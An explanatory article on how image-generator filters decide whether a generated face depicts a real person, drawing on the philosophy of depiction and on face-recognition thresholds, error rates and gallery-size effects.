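# Telling resemblance from identity when filtering AI-generated images for real people

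## What makes a picture a picture of a real person

An AI image generator is a program that turns a written description, sometimes together with a photograph, into a new picture. Companies that run these programs commonly restrict pictures of real people, especially when the person has not consented. To apply the restriction, they must decide whether a generated face merely looks like somebody or is a picture of that person. Philosophers of art have argued seriously about this distinction since the 1960s, mostly in relation to oil paintings. Engineers who build face-recognition systems and judges who hear complaints about advertisements have had to draw it too, in different ways.

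Suppose a user asks a generator for a photograph of a woman who does not exist, about thirty and dark-haired, reading on a train. The user names nobody and uploads nothing. The woman in the picture looks so much like a well-known film star that the star's fans would take her for the star. The generator has made either a picture of the star or a picture of nobody in particular that happens to look like her, and the pixels are the same in both cases.

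Here, a picture *depicts* someone if it is a picture of that particular person. (Philosophers also use the word for pictures of cats and centaurs.) *Resemblance* is similarity of appearance between a picture and a person and, unlike depiction, it comes in degrees. A *lookalike* is a person, real or generated, whose face resembles someone else's closely enough for people to confuse the two. The woman on the train is a lookalike of the film star whether or not the picture depicts the star, which is still an open question.

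### The rule and where a company can check it

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (August 2025 version), for example, barred users from editing an image or video of a real individual without that person's explicit consent, and from creating one to impersonate, harass or defraud. Users of Sora 2, the company's video generator, could upload photographs of people only after attesting that those people had agreed, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026). Neither rule helps with the woman on the train until somebody has settled whom she depicts, because if she depicts nobody, the user needed nobody's consent.

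A company can check for real people in the text request, in any uploaded photo and in the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards at all three points. Before generation starts, a language model checks the request and refuses it if it breaks policy. A monitoring model then checks whatever goes into the generator, including uploaded images, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The company worries in particular that the image model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, which its policies forbid.

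With the woman on the train, the request is innocent and there is no upload, so everything falls on the check of the output.

### Resemblance, origin and audience

People explain what makes the picture a picture of the star in three ways, and often use more than one at once. On the *resemblance account*, a picture is of whomever it looks enough like. On the *origin account*, a picture is of whomever it comes from in the right way. That person may have sat for it or stood in front of the camera, a photograph of them may have gone into making it, perhaps through the generator's training data, or the maker may have meant it to show them. On the *audience account*, a picture is of whomever its viewers take it to show.

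The origin account groups causes with intentions, although the two can differ, because both are facts about a picture's past that its surface may not reveal. Terrone makes the same distinction between history and appearance in *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, arguing that a picture's appearance prompts what viewers see in it, while its history determines what they ought to see.

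Everyone would agree that a passport photograph is a picture of its owner. It looks like her, light from her face produced it, and the border officer treats it as a picture of her. Most pictures people handle meet all three conditions, so few people ever need to say which one makes a picture show a particular person.

### Goodman's argument against resemblance

The resemblance account is the most natural of them and the easiest to automate, so the classic case against it matters here. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made that case in the opening pages of *Languages of Art* (1968). His target was the claim that one thing depicts another if and only if it appreciably resembles it. His opinion of the claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) quotes, was that "more error could hardly be compressed into so short a formula". Step by step, the argument runs:

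1. Everything resembles itself, and to the highest degree. (Resemblance is reflexive.)
2. If one thing resembles another, the other resembles it back, and just as much. (Resemblance is symmetric.)
3. Things do not in general depict themselves. (Depiction is not reflexive.)
4. When a picture depicts a thing, the thing does not in general depict the picture. (Depiction is not symmetric.)
5. So resemblance, however close, is not enough to make one thing a depiction of another.

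Resembling a person is not enough to make something a picture of that person. Aristotle resembles himself perfectly but is not a picture of himself. The Duke of Wellington resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he does not depict the portrait. Blumson (2014) discusses these examples in *Resemblance and Representation*, along with two from Goodman: cars from the same assembly line look almost identical but depict nothing, and most paintings look more like other paintings than like what they show.

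Resemblance alone does not make one thing a depiction of another. Everything resembles itself, and if one thing resembles another, the second also resembles the first. If resemblance were enough for depiction, everything would depict itself, and every sitter would depict her own portrait.

Counting only resemblance in certain respects, such as the shape of the face or the spacing of the eyes, does not repair the account because, as Blumson explains, resemblance in any respect is also reflexive and symmetric. The similarity scores that face-recognition systems compute have the same problem. They are normally the same whichever face is entered first, and a more precise score would still measure only resemblance.

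Goodman's argument is sound, but it establishes less than its fame suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no philosopher had proposed the formula he attacked, and a defender of resemblance can accept his conclusion. Resemblance may explain what makes a portrait a picture rather than a verbal description, while something else determines whose portrait it is. John Hyman, who defends a theory of this kind, compares two portraits of Tolstoy. Kramskoy painted him in 1873, dark-haired and seated in a black smock; Repin painted him in 1901, grey-haired and standing in a white one. Resemblance in shape and colour explains how each picture presents its man, but not what makes him the same man in both. Hyman explains that, in the normal case, by what the painter intended.

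Goodman went further and held that resemblance is irrelevant. In his view a picture is a label that denotes its subject as a name denotes its bearer, though a label need not denote exactly one thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005), he allowed that a picture of an eagle in a dictionary denotes every eagle, and that a picture of a unicorn denotes nothing. The lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation* explain that he used the hyphenated term "man-picture" for a kind of picture, leaving open whether the picture represents any actual man. In these terms, the user on the train asked for a woman-picture that denotes no woman, and any complaint would be that the generator produced one that denotes the star.

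Goodman's theory is weak at explaining what ties a picture to one person rather than another. He held that a picture's subject depends only on the colours on its surface and the rules of its pictorial system. His critics reply that a portrait would then show everyone who fits it, and that nobody could paint an inaccurate portrait, since an inaccurate portrait of the Duke would be an accurate one of somebody else. A filter that used only pixels and fixed rules to decide whom an image shows would have both problems.

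### Wollheim's standard of correctness

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim held that looking at a picture involves *seeing-in*, in which the viewer is aware of a marked surface and at the same time sees a man or a bison in it. People can see many things in a surface, including faces in a stained wall, so something has to determine which one is right. Wollheim's essay *Seeing-as, seeing-in, and pictorial representation* (2015), which first appeared in 1980, calls this a standard of correctness and derives it from the maker's intention. Wittgenstein had already given intention as the obvious answer to what makes a portrait the portrait of so-and-so.

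In an example Terrone quotes, Wollheim says he normally sees Henry VIII in Holbein's portrait of the king, but after watching too many old films he may see Charles Laughton, an actor who had played Henry. Holbein meant people to see Henry, so the picture is of Henry, and a viewer who sees Laughton is mistaken, however vivid the experience.

In *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, Newall (2011) condenses the theory into two conditions. A surface depicts a thing if and only if viewers can see that thing in it and its maker intends them to. Intention alone does not make a scribble a portrait, because under the standard the thing depicted must be one that a competent, informed viewer could see in the surface. If the artist is so clumsy that no such thing matches what he meant to depict, then on Wollheim's view the picture represents no one.

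Critics have found it too simple to say that the maker's intention alone decides whom a picture depicts. A speaker can say something other than what she means, and it is hard to see why a picture couldn't likewise depict someone its maker didn't intend. This objection matters for the woman on the train, because the user had nobody in particular in mind. If intention alone decided, the picture would not be of a real person.

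Intention also fails to explain accidental photographs. If a relative's head bobs up in the frame, or a thumb slips and sets off the shutter, the photograph still shows whatever was in front of the lens. Robert Hopkins has tried to defend the role of intention by appealing to the camera's designer, who meant the device to depict whatever it points at. Newall doubts that one inventor's intention could govern how the whole world reads photographs, since people would read accidental ones the same way even if Daguerre had intended something else. Newall therefore gives photographs a causal standard. A photograph depicts a person because she was in front of the camera, and it would not have depicted her if she had not been there. The standards for drawings and photographs differ because people use drawings to convey what they mean and photographs to find out what was there.

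A generated image fits neither standard well. The prompt expresses an intention, but that intention covers only the dark hair and the train and leaves the face to the generator. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, points out that an output can resemble a person named in the prompt whatever the user believes, and in this respect generated images are like photographs. Someone who types a real person's name, thinking it belongs to a character in a novel, may well get the real person's face. But nobody stood in front of a camera for the generated image. Applied to such an image, Newall's causal test becomes a question about training, which is whether the woman's face would have come out differently if the generator had never processed a photograph of the star. That question has an answer in principle, but the answer is hard to get.

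Masotti (2026), in *Depiction and synthetic images*, is even more pessimistic. He argues that generated images are strong counterexamples to the intention standard and that every response to them is unsatisfactory. Theories that do without intention also face serious counterexamples, and the revised intention theories look implausible. One could also hold that generated images depict nothing, but this has consequences that are hard to accept, some of them ethical. For example, a company that held this view could not object to a sexual deepfake on the ground that it depicts the victim.

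### Four hard cases

Ordinary portraits cannot decide between resemblance, origin and audience, since all of them give the same verdict. Odder pictures can.

Ann and Beth are identical twins. Ann lets a friend upload her photograph to an image generator, which puts her on a beach. The result resembles both twins equally, so on the resemblance account it is a picture of both. That is wrong, because no photograph of Beth went into it and nobody meant to show her. On the audience account, it is a picture of Ann in Ann's office and of Beth in Beth's. Only the origin account gives the right answer, that it is a picture of Ann, though this may not console Beth when her colleagues pass it round. The same problem can arise without twins. Casanova, in a passage that Blumson prints as an epigraph, recalls a portrait that resembled two women who did not resemble each other.

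An illustrator might invent a face for a book cover that happens to match the face of a dentist in another city, though neither has heard of the other. On the resemblance account, the cover is a picture of the dentist, and the dentist's patients, who are the relevant audience, will agree. The best-known discussion of such a case, in Putnam's *Brains in a vat*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Putnam imagines an ant whose track in the sand happens to form a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to draw him, and Putnam thinks most people, on a little reflection, would say that it has not depicted him. In a less extreme example, Newall sees a friend's face in a portrait by Pontormo, but the portrait is still of the Florentine nobleman who sat for it.

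A picture does not depict a person just because many viewers see that person in it. The philosopher Flint Schier described a blank canvas that gives people the illusion of seeing a portrait of Marilyn Monroe. Even if a whole gallery of visitors agreed about what they saw, the canvas would presumably still depict nothing.

A generator may well have processed thousands of photographs of a film star, whereas the ant had never come across Churchill. If those photographs shaped the face of the woman on the train, her resemblance to the star had little to do with chance, even though the picture looks like another chance portrait and the user would certainly describe it as one.

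The origin account has done well so far, but it does badly with a hired lookalike. An advertiser who cannot afford a film star hires a woman who looks like her, copies the star's hairstyle and photographs the woman beside a car. The hired woman stood in front of the camera, but the advertiser meant readers to see the star. Under Newall's rule for photographs, what caused the picture matters more than what the advertiser intended, so the advertisement depicts an unknown model and not the star. That is true as far as it goes, but it misses the purpose of the picture. The audience account does better, because readers take the woman for the star, as the advertiser hoped. On the resemblance account, the picture depicts both women.

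Painters have used stand-ins for centuries. Rembrandt is widely thought to have had his companion Hendrickje Stoffels pose for his *Bathsheba*. The painting shows both women, and Newall calls Bathsheba its primary subject and Stoffels its secondary one, since Rembrandt depicts Bathsheba by depicting his model. One could likewise say that the advertisement depicts the star by depicting the hired woman. Intention would then have to help determine what a photograph depicts, as it does for a painting, and Terrone, following Hopkins, thinks it sometimes does. Courts have ruled on real advertisements of this kind using their own tests.

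The last case is a caricature. A cartoonist draws a politician with a huge chin and tiny eyes. The proportions don't match the man's face, but newspaper readers recognize him at once. Under any resemblance account that relies on overall similarity, the drawing is not of him. Under an account based on either the cartoonist's intention or the readers' response, it is, which is the correct result.

Catharine Abell's theory allows a defender of resemblance to say that the caricature resembles the politician in the few respects that matter. On her view, a picture must resemble its subject in the relevant respects, closely enough to capture the subject's overall appearance and distinguish it from things nobody would ordinarily confuse it with. The artist's communicative intentions determine which respects are relevant. The drawing and the newspaper page around it can offer clues to those intentions,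 but the drawing's similarity to a photograph of the politician cannot do so alone.

### What an output filter has to go on

The origin account gives the best answers overall, except for hired lookalikes, but its evidence is the hardest to obtain from a finished picture. An output filter can use the pixels to measure how closely a face resembles stored photographs of known people, but it can't directly measure what the user had in mind or which training photographs shaped the face. No one has viewed the picture yet, so a company can only predict what viewers would think, and resemblance is a poor basis for predicting that with caricatures.

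The earlier checks can supply some of the missing evidence. A name in the text request is evidence of intention, and an uploaded photograph is very good evidence of causal origin. OpenAI trained its monitoring model to reason about a prompt's intent as well as OpenAI's content policies, so in practice a check on the output can use more than the pixels. But in the case of the woman on the train, there is no name or upload to pass along.

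A generated face's close resemblance to the star does not prove that it was derived from her photographs. Medical researchers relied on appearance in a similar way when they noticed the shape of the left breast in Rembrandt's *Bathsheba* and proposed that Stoffels had cancer, tuberculous mastitis or some other condition. Newall objects that they are reading a painting as though it were a photograph. Rembrandt could have painted from memory, from imagination or from another picture, and a painting is not a reliable record of anything its maker did not mean to record. How reliably a generated face records its sources depends on the generator and on how often the person appears in the training data. Two generators could produce identical pictures of the woman on the train, one by reproducing the star's face from training photographs and the other by accident, and a filter that had only the picture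 would have to treat them alike.

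## How a face similarity score becomes a yes or no

Engineers built face-recognition software to tell whether two photographs show the same person, and a company that screens generated images can use it almost unchanged. Suppose the company stores photographs of several thousand public figures, including the film star, and its generator has produced the image of the woman on the train.

### From a picture to a score

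The filter would follow much the same sequence that Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes for identity checks. (Patrick Grother works on face recognition at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

1. Detection: a program finds the face and marks a few points on it, such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.
2. Alignment: it rotates and scales the picture until those points sit in standard positions, then crops away the rest. The train and the book disappear here, along with much of the hair.
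3. Embedding: a neural network turns the cropped face into a list of numbers, the *face embedding*.
4. Comparison: the program compares this embedding with the stored embedding of every face in the *reference gallery*. Each comparison gives a *similarity score*.
5. Decision: if the highest score reaches a set *threshold*, the program declares the two faces to be the same person.

Meta already runs a filter of this kind against fraudulent advertisements. According to its *How we are using facial recognition technology on images to keep people*, the company computes embeddings from photographs of public figures and compares them with the faces in suspected scam advertisements. A match identifies whose face appears but does not by itself get the advertisement removed, because a separate check determines whether someone is misusing the face.

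The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If each embedding is an arrow starting from a common point, the score depends on how nearly the two arrows point the same way and ignores how long they are:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Arrows pointing in the same direction score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and arrows pointing in opposite directions score −1.

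Real embeddings often have 512 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the embedding of the star's stored photograph is (2, 1, 2), that of the woman on the train is (2, 2, 1), and that of a second generated woman is (1, −2, 2). Each vector has length 3, so we multiply the matching numbers in two vectors, add the products, and divide by 3 × 3 = 9 to get the score. Against the star, the woman on the train scores (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89, an angle of 27 degrees, and the second woman scores (2 − 2 + 4)/9 = 0.44, an angle of 64 degrees. A threshold of 0.5 would block only the first woman's picture, while 0.4 would block both. We can't tell from the vectors alone which threshold is better.

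### How training pulls one person's photographs together

An untrained network would scatter the star's photographs in all directions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a training method that researchers still use when they measure generated faces. One of its training sets held 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, with each photograph labeled by person.

During training, each of these people has a centre, which is an arrow like the embeddings. The network computes an embedding for a photograph, and the training program measures the embedding's angle θ to the right person's centre and its angles to everyone else's. In the older method, the program turns the cosines of these angles into probabilities and penalises the network when the right person's probability is low. Reducing the penalty moves the embedding towards the right person's centre and away from the others.

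The trouble is that this penalty almost vanishes once a photograph is somewhat nearer to its own centre than to any other, so the clusters of two people can end up nearly touching. ArcFace prevents this by adding a fixed angle m, the *margin*, to θ before working out the penalty:

loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

The sum runs over all the other people in the training set, and θⱼ is the angle to the centre of person j. Deng and colleagues set the scale s to 64 and the margin m to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

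Suppose a photograph of the star lies 60 degrees from her own centre and 70 degrees from the nearest other centre. The cosines are 0.50 and 0.34, and multiplying by 64 gives 32 and 22. These are exponents, so the star's term is already more than 20,000 times larger than the other person's, and the older method would leave the photograph where it is. With the margin, the program treats the photograph as though it lay 89 degrees from her centre. Her exponent falls to about 1.5, far below the other person's 22, so the penalty becomes large. It shrinks only when the photograph is some 29 degrees nearer to its own centre than to any other.

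In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the angle between a photograph's embedding and the centre for that person fell from around 90 degrees to around 30 during training. They then discarded the centres and kept the network, which can compute an embedding for a person who was not in the training set, or for a face that belongs to nobody.

### Two kinds of error

A *false match* occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold. The *false match rate* is the share of different-person comparisons that produce a false match. A *false non-match* occurs when two images of the same person score below the threshold, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of same-person comparisons that produce a false non-match. In a filter, a false match can block a harmless picture, and a false non-match can let through a picture of someone who never agreed to it.

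In practice, some different-person pairs score higher than some same-person pairs, so any threshold will make some mistakes. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 pairs of each kind.

| Similarity score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 5 | 940 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 15 | 45 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 40 | 12 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 90 | 3 |
| above 0.5 | 850 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.3, the system makes 15 false matches and 20 false non-matches, so the rates are 1.5% and 2%. Raising it to 0.4 cuts the false match rate to 0.3% but triples the false non-match rate to 6%. At 0.5, the system makes no false matches but misses 15% of the same-person pairs. Moving the threshold reduces one error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better network or better pictures.

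Some groups of people are especially hard to tell apart, such as patients who share a rare genetic disease that affects the face. In *FaceKit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ArcFace scores for 309 pairs of photographs of the same patient with scores for 208,551 pairs of different patients who shared a syndrome. Many of the patients were children. The two sets of scores were mostly distinct but overlapped at the edges, so no threshold could separate the patients without error.

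### Where the threshold comes from

Engineers usually choose the false match rate first. They score many pairs of photographs known to show different people, then set the threshold at the score that only one pair in a thousand, or one in a million, reaches. They then count how many same-person pairs fall below it. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, explain that security systems use this order because the two errors are not equally serious.

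The owner of a system sets the threshold to implement a policy, according to Grother, so the false match rate is a choice. Apple claims a rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones. Frontex, the European border agency, recommends a minimum standard of one in a thousand.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, adopted the Frontex figure and set their thresholds using the different-person pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a long-established public test set. Its standard list has 3,000 such pairs, so at one in a thousand, each threshold depended on the scores of about three pairs. A single wrong label among them could have shifted the threshold.

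A score of 0.4 can't be interpreted without knowing which network produced it. Grother shows this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave the pair a score of 0.4118. This was a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of photographs of different people score that high on that software. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair a higher score, 0.562, but the match failed because one in 500 different-person pairs score that high on NEC's software. A third company's algorithm, which uses its own scale, gave the pair a score of 6,803.72.

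Networks that all use cosine similarity can still need different thresholds. Chen and colleagues ran one set of patient photographs through three networks and looked for the threshold at which 1% of new patients would falsely match somebody already in the collection. Converted from distances to similarities, the thresholds were 0.68 for ArcFace, 0.69 for AdaFace and 0.50 for LVFace. Two faces that scored 0.6 would have counted as the same person with LVFace and as different people with the other two.

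The right threshold depends on the test set as well as the network. Randomly paired strangers often differ in sex and age, and almost any network gives such pairs low scores. If the strangers in each pair are of the same sex and age, or are children with the same syndrome, more pairs score high and the threshold has to rise to keep the same false match rate.

### Current accuracy

NIST continuously tests face-recognition software from companies and laboratories on photographs that the developers never see. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* calls this programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). It includes a track for comparing one photograph with another. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises the results as of 19 October 2026, with one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology sells face-recognition software and has its own entry, which did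 not come first in any of the tests. All the comparisons were between people of the same sex.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | False non-match rate, best | False non-match rate, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
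| Visa and border photographs, heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and unsupervised kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best software misses about one same-person pair in 500 when the photographs show cooperative, well-lit adults, even if they were taken more than a decade apart. The best software misses about one in 30 with pictures from kiosk cameras, which have no operator, often shoot from above and sometimes cut off part of the face.

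The best software is far enough ahead of the median that a company's choice matters a good deal. Earlier in 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that the newcomer Iris ID ranked 112th on pairs of border photographs, with a false non-match rate of 1.08%, nearly four times the best rate in the October table.

These rates are for a single comparison. A filter makes one comparison for every face in its gallery, which multiplies the chances of a false match. Error rates also differ between demographic groups.

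The results also depend on using the kind of pictures the software was built for, a range Grother calls the *capture envelope*. In his specification, the head should turn or nod no more than 5 degrees and tilt no more than 8. Outside this range, the trade-off between the two errors no longer holds. As the head turns further to the side, false matches and false non-matches both become more frequent at the same threshold. A face only 32 by 24 pixels can also score high against a stranger, apparently because it has too little detail to tell people apart.

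### When nobody sat for the picture

To count false matches, an engineer has to know that two faces belong to different people. The woman on the train is AI-generated, so there is no record of who she is. If she scores above the threshold against the star, whether the match is false depends on whether the picture depicts the star or nobody, which is the question the filter was supposed to help answer.

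Researchers who want a false match rate for generated faces have to adopt a convention about which faces count as the same person. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) openly treats every generated portrait as a different individual, so any match between two of them is false by definition. With a common open-source network and a threshold of 0.45, about 6.4% of the pairs from the image generator HiDream matched. The network may separate generated faces poorly, or HiDream may keep producing much the same few faces. The convention doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts a match as false even if the generator drew the same person twice.

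In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) report an average similarity score instead of declaring matches. They asked four image generators for pictures of 1,269 named public figures, four pictures per name, and averaged the cosine similarity between those pictures and the person's Wikipedia photograph. They call this average a noisy proxy for whether the generator has memorised the face, because the embeddings contain errors and the generator's outputs vary.

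Thresholds set using real photographs can be badly wrong for generated faces. In their leakage study, Borsukiewicz and colleagues searched for the closest real face to each synthetic face in nine large collections. They counted a match when the score passed the face recognition network's threshold for a nominal false match rate of one in a thousand. When they compared one collection, HyperFace, with a set of celebrity photographs called CelebA, 0.3% of the synthetic faces matched a real person on the network IResNet18, 57.4% on TransFace, and 97.4% on EdgeFace.

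Some of the matches also made no sense as evidence of copying. All nine collections matched real people in another set of photographs at a rate of 100%, although several of the generators had never used that set. The set's size is part of the explanation, since a search for the closest face among nearly half a million photographs will find a fairly close one. But size can't explain why three networks gave such different results when searching the same celebrity photographs.

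To avoid this problem, the team dropped the fixed threshold. They averaged the scores of five networks to measure how close each synthetic face came to its nearest real face, and how close each real face came to its nearest stranger. Their measure, Scaled Overlap, is 100 times the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic face is closer to its nearest match than a randomly chosen real face is to its own. A value of 50 means that synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real strangers are to one another. Scaled Overlap describes a whole collection, so it cannot be used to judge a single picture, but a filter could similarly compare a generated face's resemblance to a real person with the resemblance found between strangers.

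Chen and colleagues set their threshold using faces like the ones they were testing. They trained a generator on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients and held out 957 photographs of 661 others. They then chose the threshold at which 1% of the held-out photographs would match a patient in the training set. Of 4,746 generated faces, 0.17% matched on ArcFace, 0.13% on AdaFace and 0.15% on LVFace. At a looser threshold, where 5% of the held-out photographs matched, about 3% of the generated faces did. The generated faces were less likely than those of real strangers with the same syndrome to match somebody in the training set, and the three networks gave similar rates. The choice of threshold probably accounts for much of that similarity, though the comparison with the leakage study is loose because the generators, faces and networks all differ.

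Strict thresholds remain a problem even with the better synthetic faces. In the benchmarking study, Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran 24 networks on 12 synthetic and 7 real test sets to see whether the same networks did well on both kinds. For the two best synthetic sets, the correlation with results on the real sets was 0.98 at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, but about 0.8 at the threshold strict enough to allow no false matches. The team attributes the drop to pairs of supposedly different synthetic people who look unusually alike. A filter that tries to avoid blocking harmless pictures uses a threshold close to the strict one.

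### Drawings, age and blended faces

All of these experiments used realistic faces, but people also ask generators for watercolours, cartoons and portraits with porcelain-like skin. A threshold chosen from tests on photographs may not work for watercolours, so a company would have to test those separately, with people deciding whom each one shows.

A filter may find no face to score. Chen and colleagues' software found none in 39 of their 4,785 generated images, and they left those images out. A filter must either pass or block such an image, and its detector will probably miss stylised faces more often than realistic ones.

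Smoothing removes fine detail, as low resolution does, so it may also raise the similarity scores between strangers. This is a guess based on Grother's results on tiny images, which did not involve smoothed faces. A cartoonist's exaggerations would more likely lower the score, because they move the features away from their positions in the stored photograph.

Generators can also change a person's age by decades. In one test Grother reports, an algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million people for adults whose stored photographs were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. An image of the film star at eighty is harder still to match, because nobody knows what she will look like, and the generator's version may not resemble either her present face or her future one.

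A face that blends two people can match both of them. Passport fraudsters make such faces deliberately. An accomplice applies for a passport with a photograph that mixes his own face with someone else's, and both men can then travel on it. The cosine formula shows why this can work. The star from before has the embedding (2, 1, 2). If a second actress has the embedding (2, −2, −1), their score against each other is 0, meaning no similarity. Adding the two embeddings gives (4, −1, 1), which scores 0.71 against each of them. The embedding of a real blended photograph may not fall exactly halfway between the two, but it will match both people if it is close enough to each to pass the threshold.

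A filter that found two matches for one face could reasonably block the picture, though it would be hard to say whom the picture depicts. Milder blending may be common. In the leakage study, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that most synthetic images draw on several real identities. Such a face may get middling scores against several people, and a small change in the threshold can then change the answer. Software for detecting blends is of limited use here. Software that examines a single image tends to miss blends made by methods it was not trained on, and the more reliable kind needs a live photograph for comparison.

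### What the score was trained to separate

The main objection to using these scores in a filter is that they reflect the differences the network was trained to detect, while the rule concerns pictures that people would recognise. Training rewards ArcFace for using any feature that helps tell 85,000 labelled people apart in crops 112 pixels wide. It does not measure whether two faces look alike to people. The network can therefore use skin details that viewers overlook, and the crop removes much of the hair that helps them recognise someone.

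There is some evidence for this gap. Chen and colleagues also measured overall visual similarity to the training photographs, using a method that does not try to identify faces. At the threshold that 5% of the real photographs passed, 8.6% of the generated images passed on overall appearance, but only about 3% passed on identity. The generated images therefore looked more like the training photographs than real ones did, although their faces matched less often. When one network matches 0.3% of a set of faces to celebrities and another matches 97.4%, they cannot both track what viewers would recognise.

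The best reply is that the score only has to predict whether people will recognise someone. The network learns from photographs labelled with who is in them, which is also what people try to work out when they recognise a face. To sort the photographs correctly, it has to find features of a person that stay the same when the light, their expression or their age changes. According to Grother, current software is far better than people at telling strangers apart, though people may do better with faces they know well. A company could show viewers a sample of its generated pictures beside the nearest faces in the gallery, and set the threshold at the score where most viewers begin to see the same person. Each network would then have its own threshold, and disagreement between networks would matter less.

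Asking viewers where to put the threshold works for realistic faces seen roughly from the front, provided that a higher score generally means more viewers would recognise the person. It doesn't help with the cartoon of the politician with the huge chin. Suppose the cartoon scores 0.2 against his photograph and a snapshot of a stranger scores 0.3. Any threshold low enough to block the cartoon would also block the snapshot.

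## Lookalikes and false matches

Suppose the woman on the train does not depict a real person. If the filter compared her only with the film star, a network with a false match rate of one in a million would almost certainly let the picture through. But the gallery also holds singers, politicians and athletes, and a match with any of them blocks the picture. The filter can therefore block harmless pictures quite often, even if it very rarely mistakes one stranger for another.

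### How false matches grow with the gallery

Let f be the false match rate for a single comparison and N the number of people in the gallery, with one photograph each.

1. The chance that an invented face does not match a particular person is 1 − f.
2. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it matches none of the N people is (1 − f)^N.
3. The chance of at least one false match is whatever remains, 1 − (1 − f)^N.

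With f at one in a million and 100,000 people in the gallery, 0.999999^100,000 is about 0.905, so the filter would flag about 9.5% of wholly invented faces. Other combinations give these shares:

| People in the gallery | f = 1 in 1,000,000 | f = 1 in 100,000 | f = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

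The last column uses the minimum standard that Frontex recommends. That standard may be good enough for a border gate that compares one traveller with one passport, but in a filter with 5,000 public figures it would block nearly everything.

When N × f is far below 1, the formula gives roughly N × f, so ten times as many people on the list means ten times as many false alarms. Grother uses the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats, with f at one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of setting off the alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day would cause about five false alarms. If a generator made a million pictures of invented people a day, a filter with the same f that checked them against 100,000 public figures would wrongly flag about 95,000 of them.

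The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the gallery grows. With 100,000 people in the gallery, f would have to be about one in 100 million for the filter to flag only one invented face in a thousand. At that threshold, the filter would also miss more fakes of real people. The formula applies only to software that searches by making N separate comparisons. Some programs search differently, and their false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, so a company would have to test its own software on a full-sized gallery.

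A larger gallery also contains closer lookalikes. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. They used police photographs of African-American men only, so that just the gallery size would vary. For each of up to eight men, they used ArcFace to find the most similar stranger in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. The average cosine similarity between the man and that stranger rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41.

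The researchers then tested whether people would confuse the two men. Each of 104 students studied photographs of a man, took a one-minute break, and looked for him among six photographs. When the closest stranger had taken his place, students picked the stranger 8% of the time if he came from the smallest gallery, 9% if he came from the middle one, and 20% if he came from the largest. Nearly all of the increase came between the middle and largest galleries, which makes the pattern less certain, because the largest gallery came from a later release of the photographs and two of the men changed between phases of the experiment. Still, the strangers from the largest gallery fooled both people and the software.

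### Why the comparisons are not independent

The formula treats the 100,000 comparisons as independent, but they all involve the same generated face. If the star and her sister are both in the gallery, a face that matches one will probably match the other. A face with ordinary features may match dozens of people, while a more unusual one may match nobody.

This clustering lowers the share of faces that the filter flags. Each invented face gets an average of N × f = 0.1 false matches, but if some faces get several, more faces must get none. If that average is right, the filter flags at most 10% of faces, and possibly far fewer. For example, if every flagged face matched exactly ten people, the filter would flag only 1% of faces.

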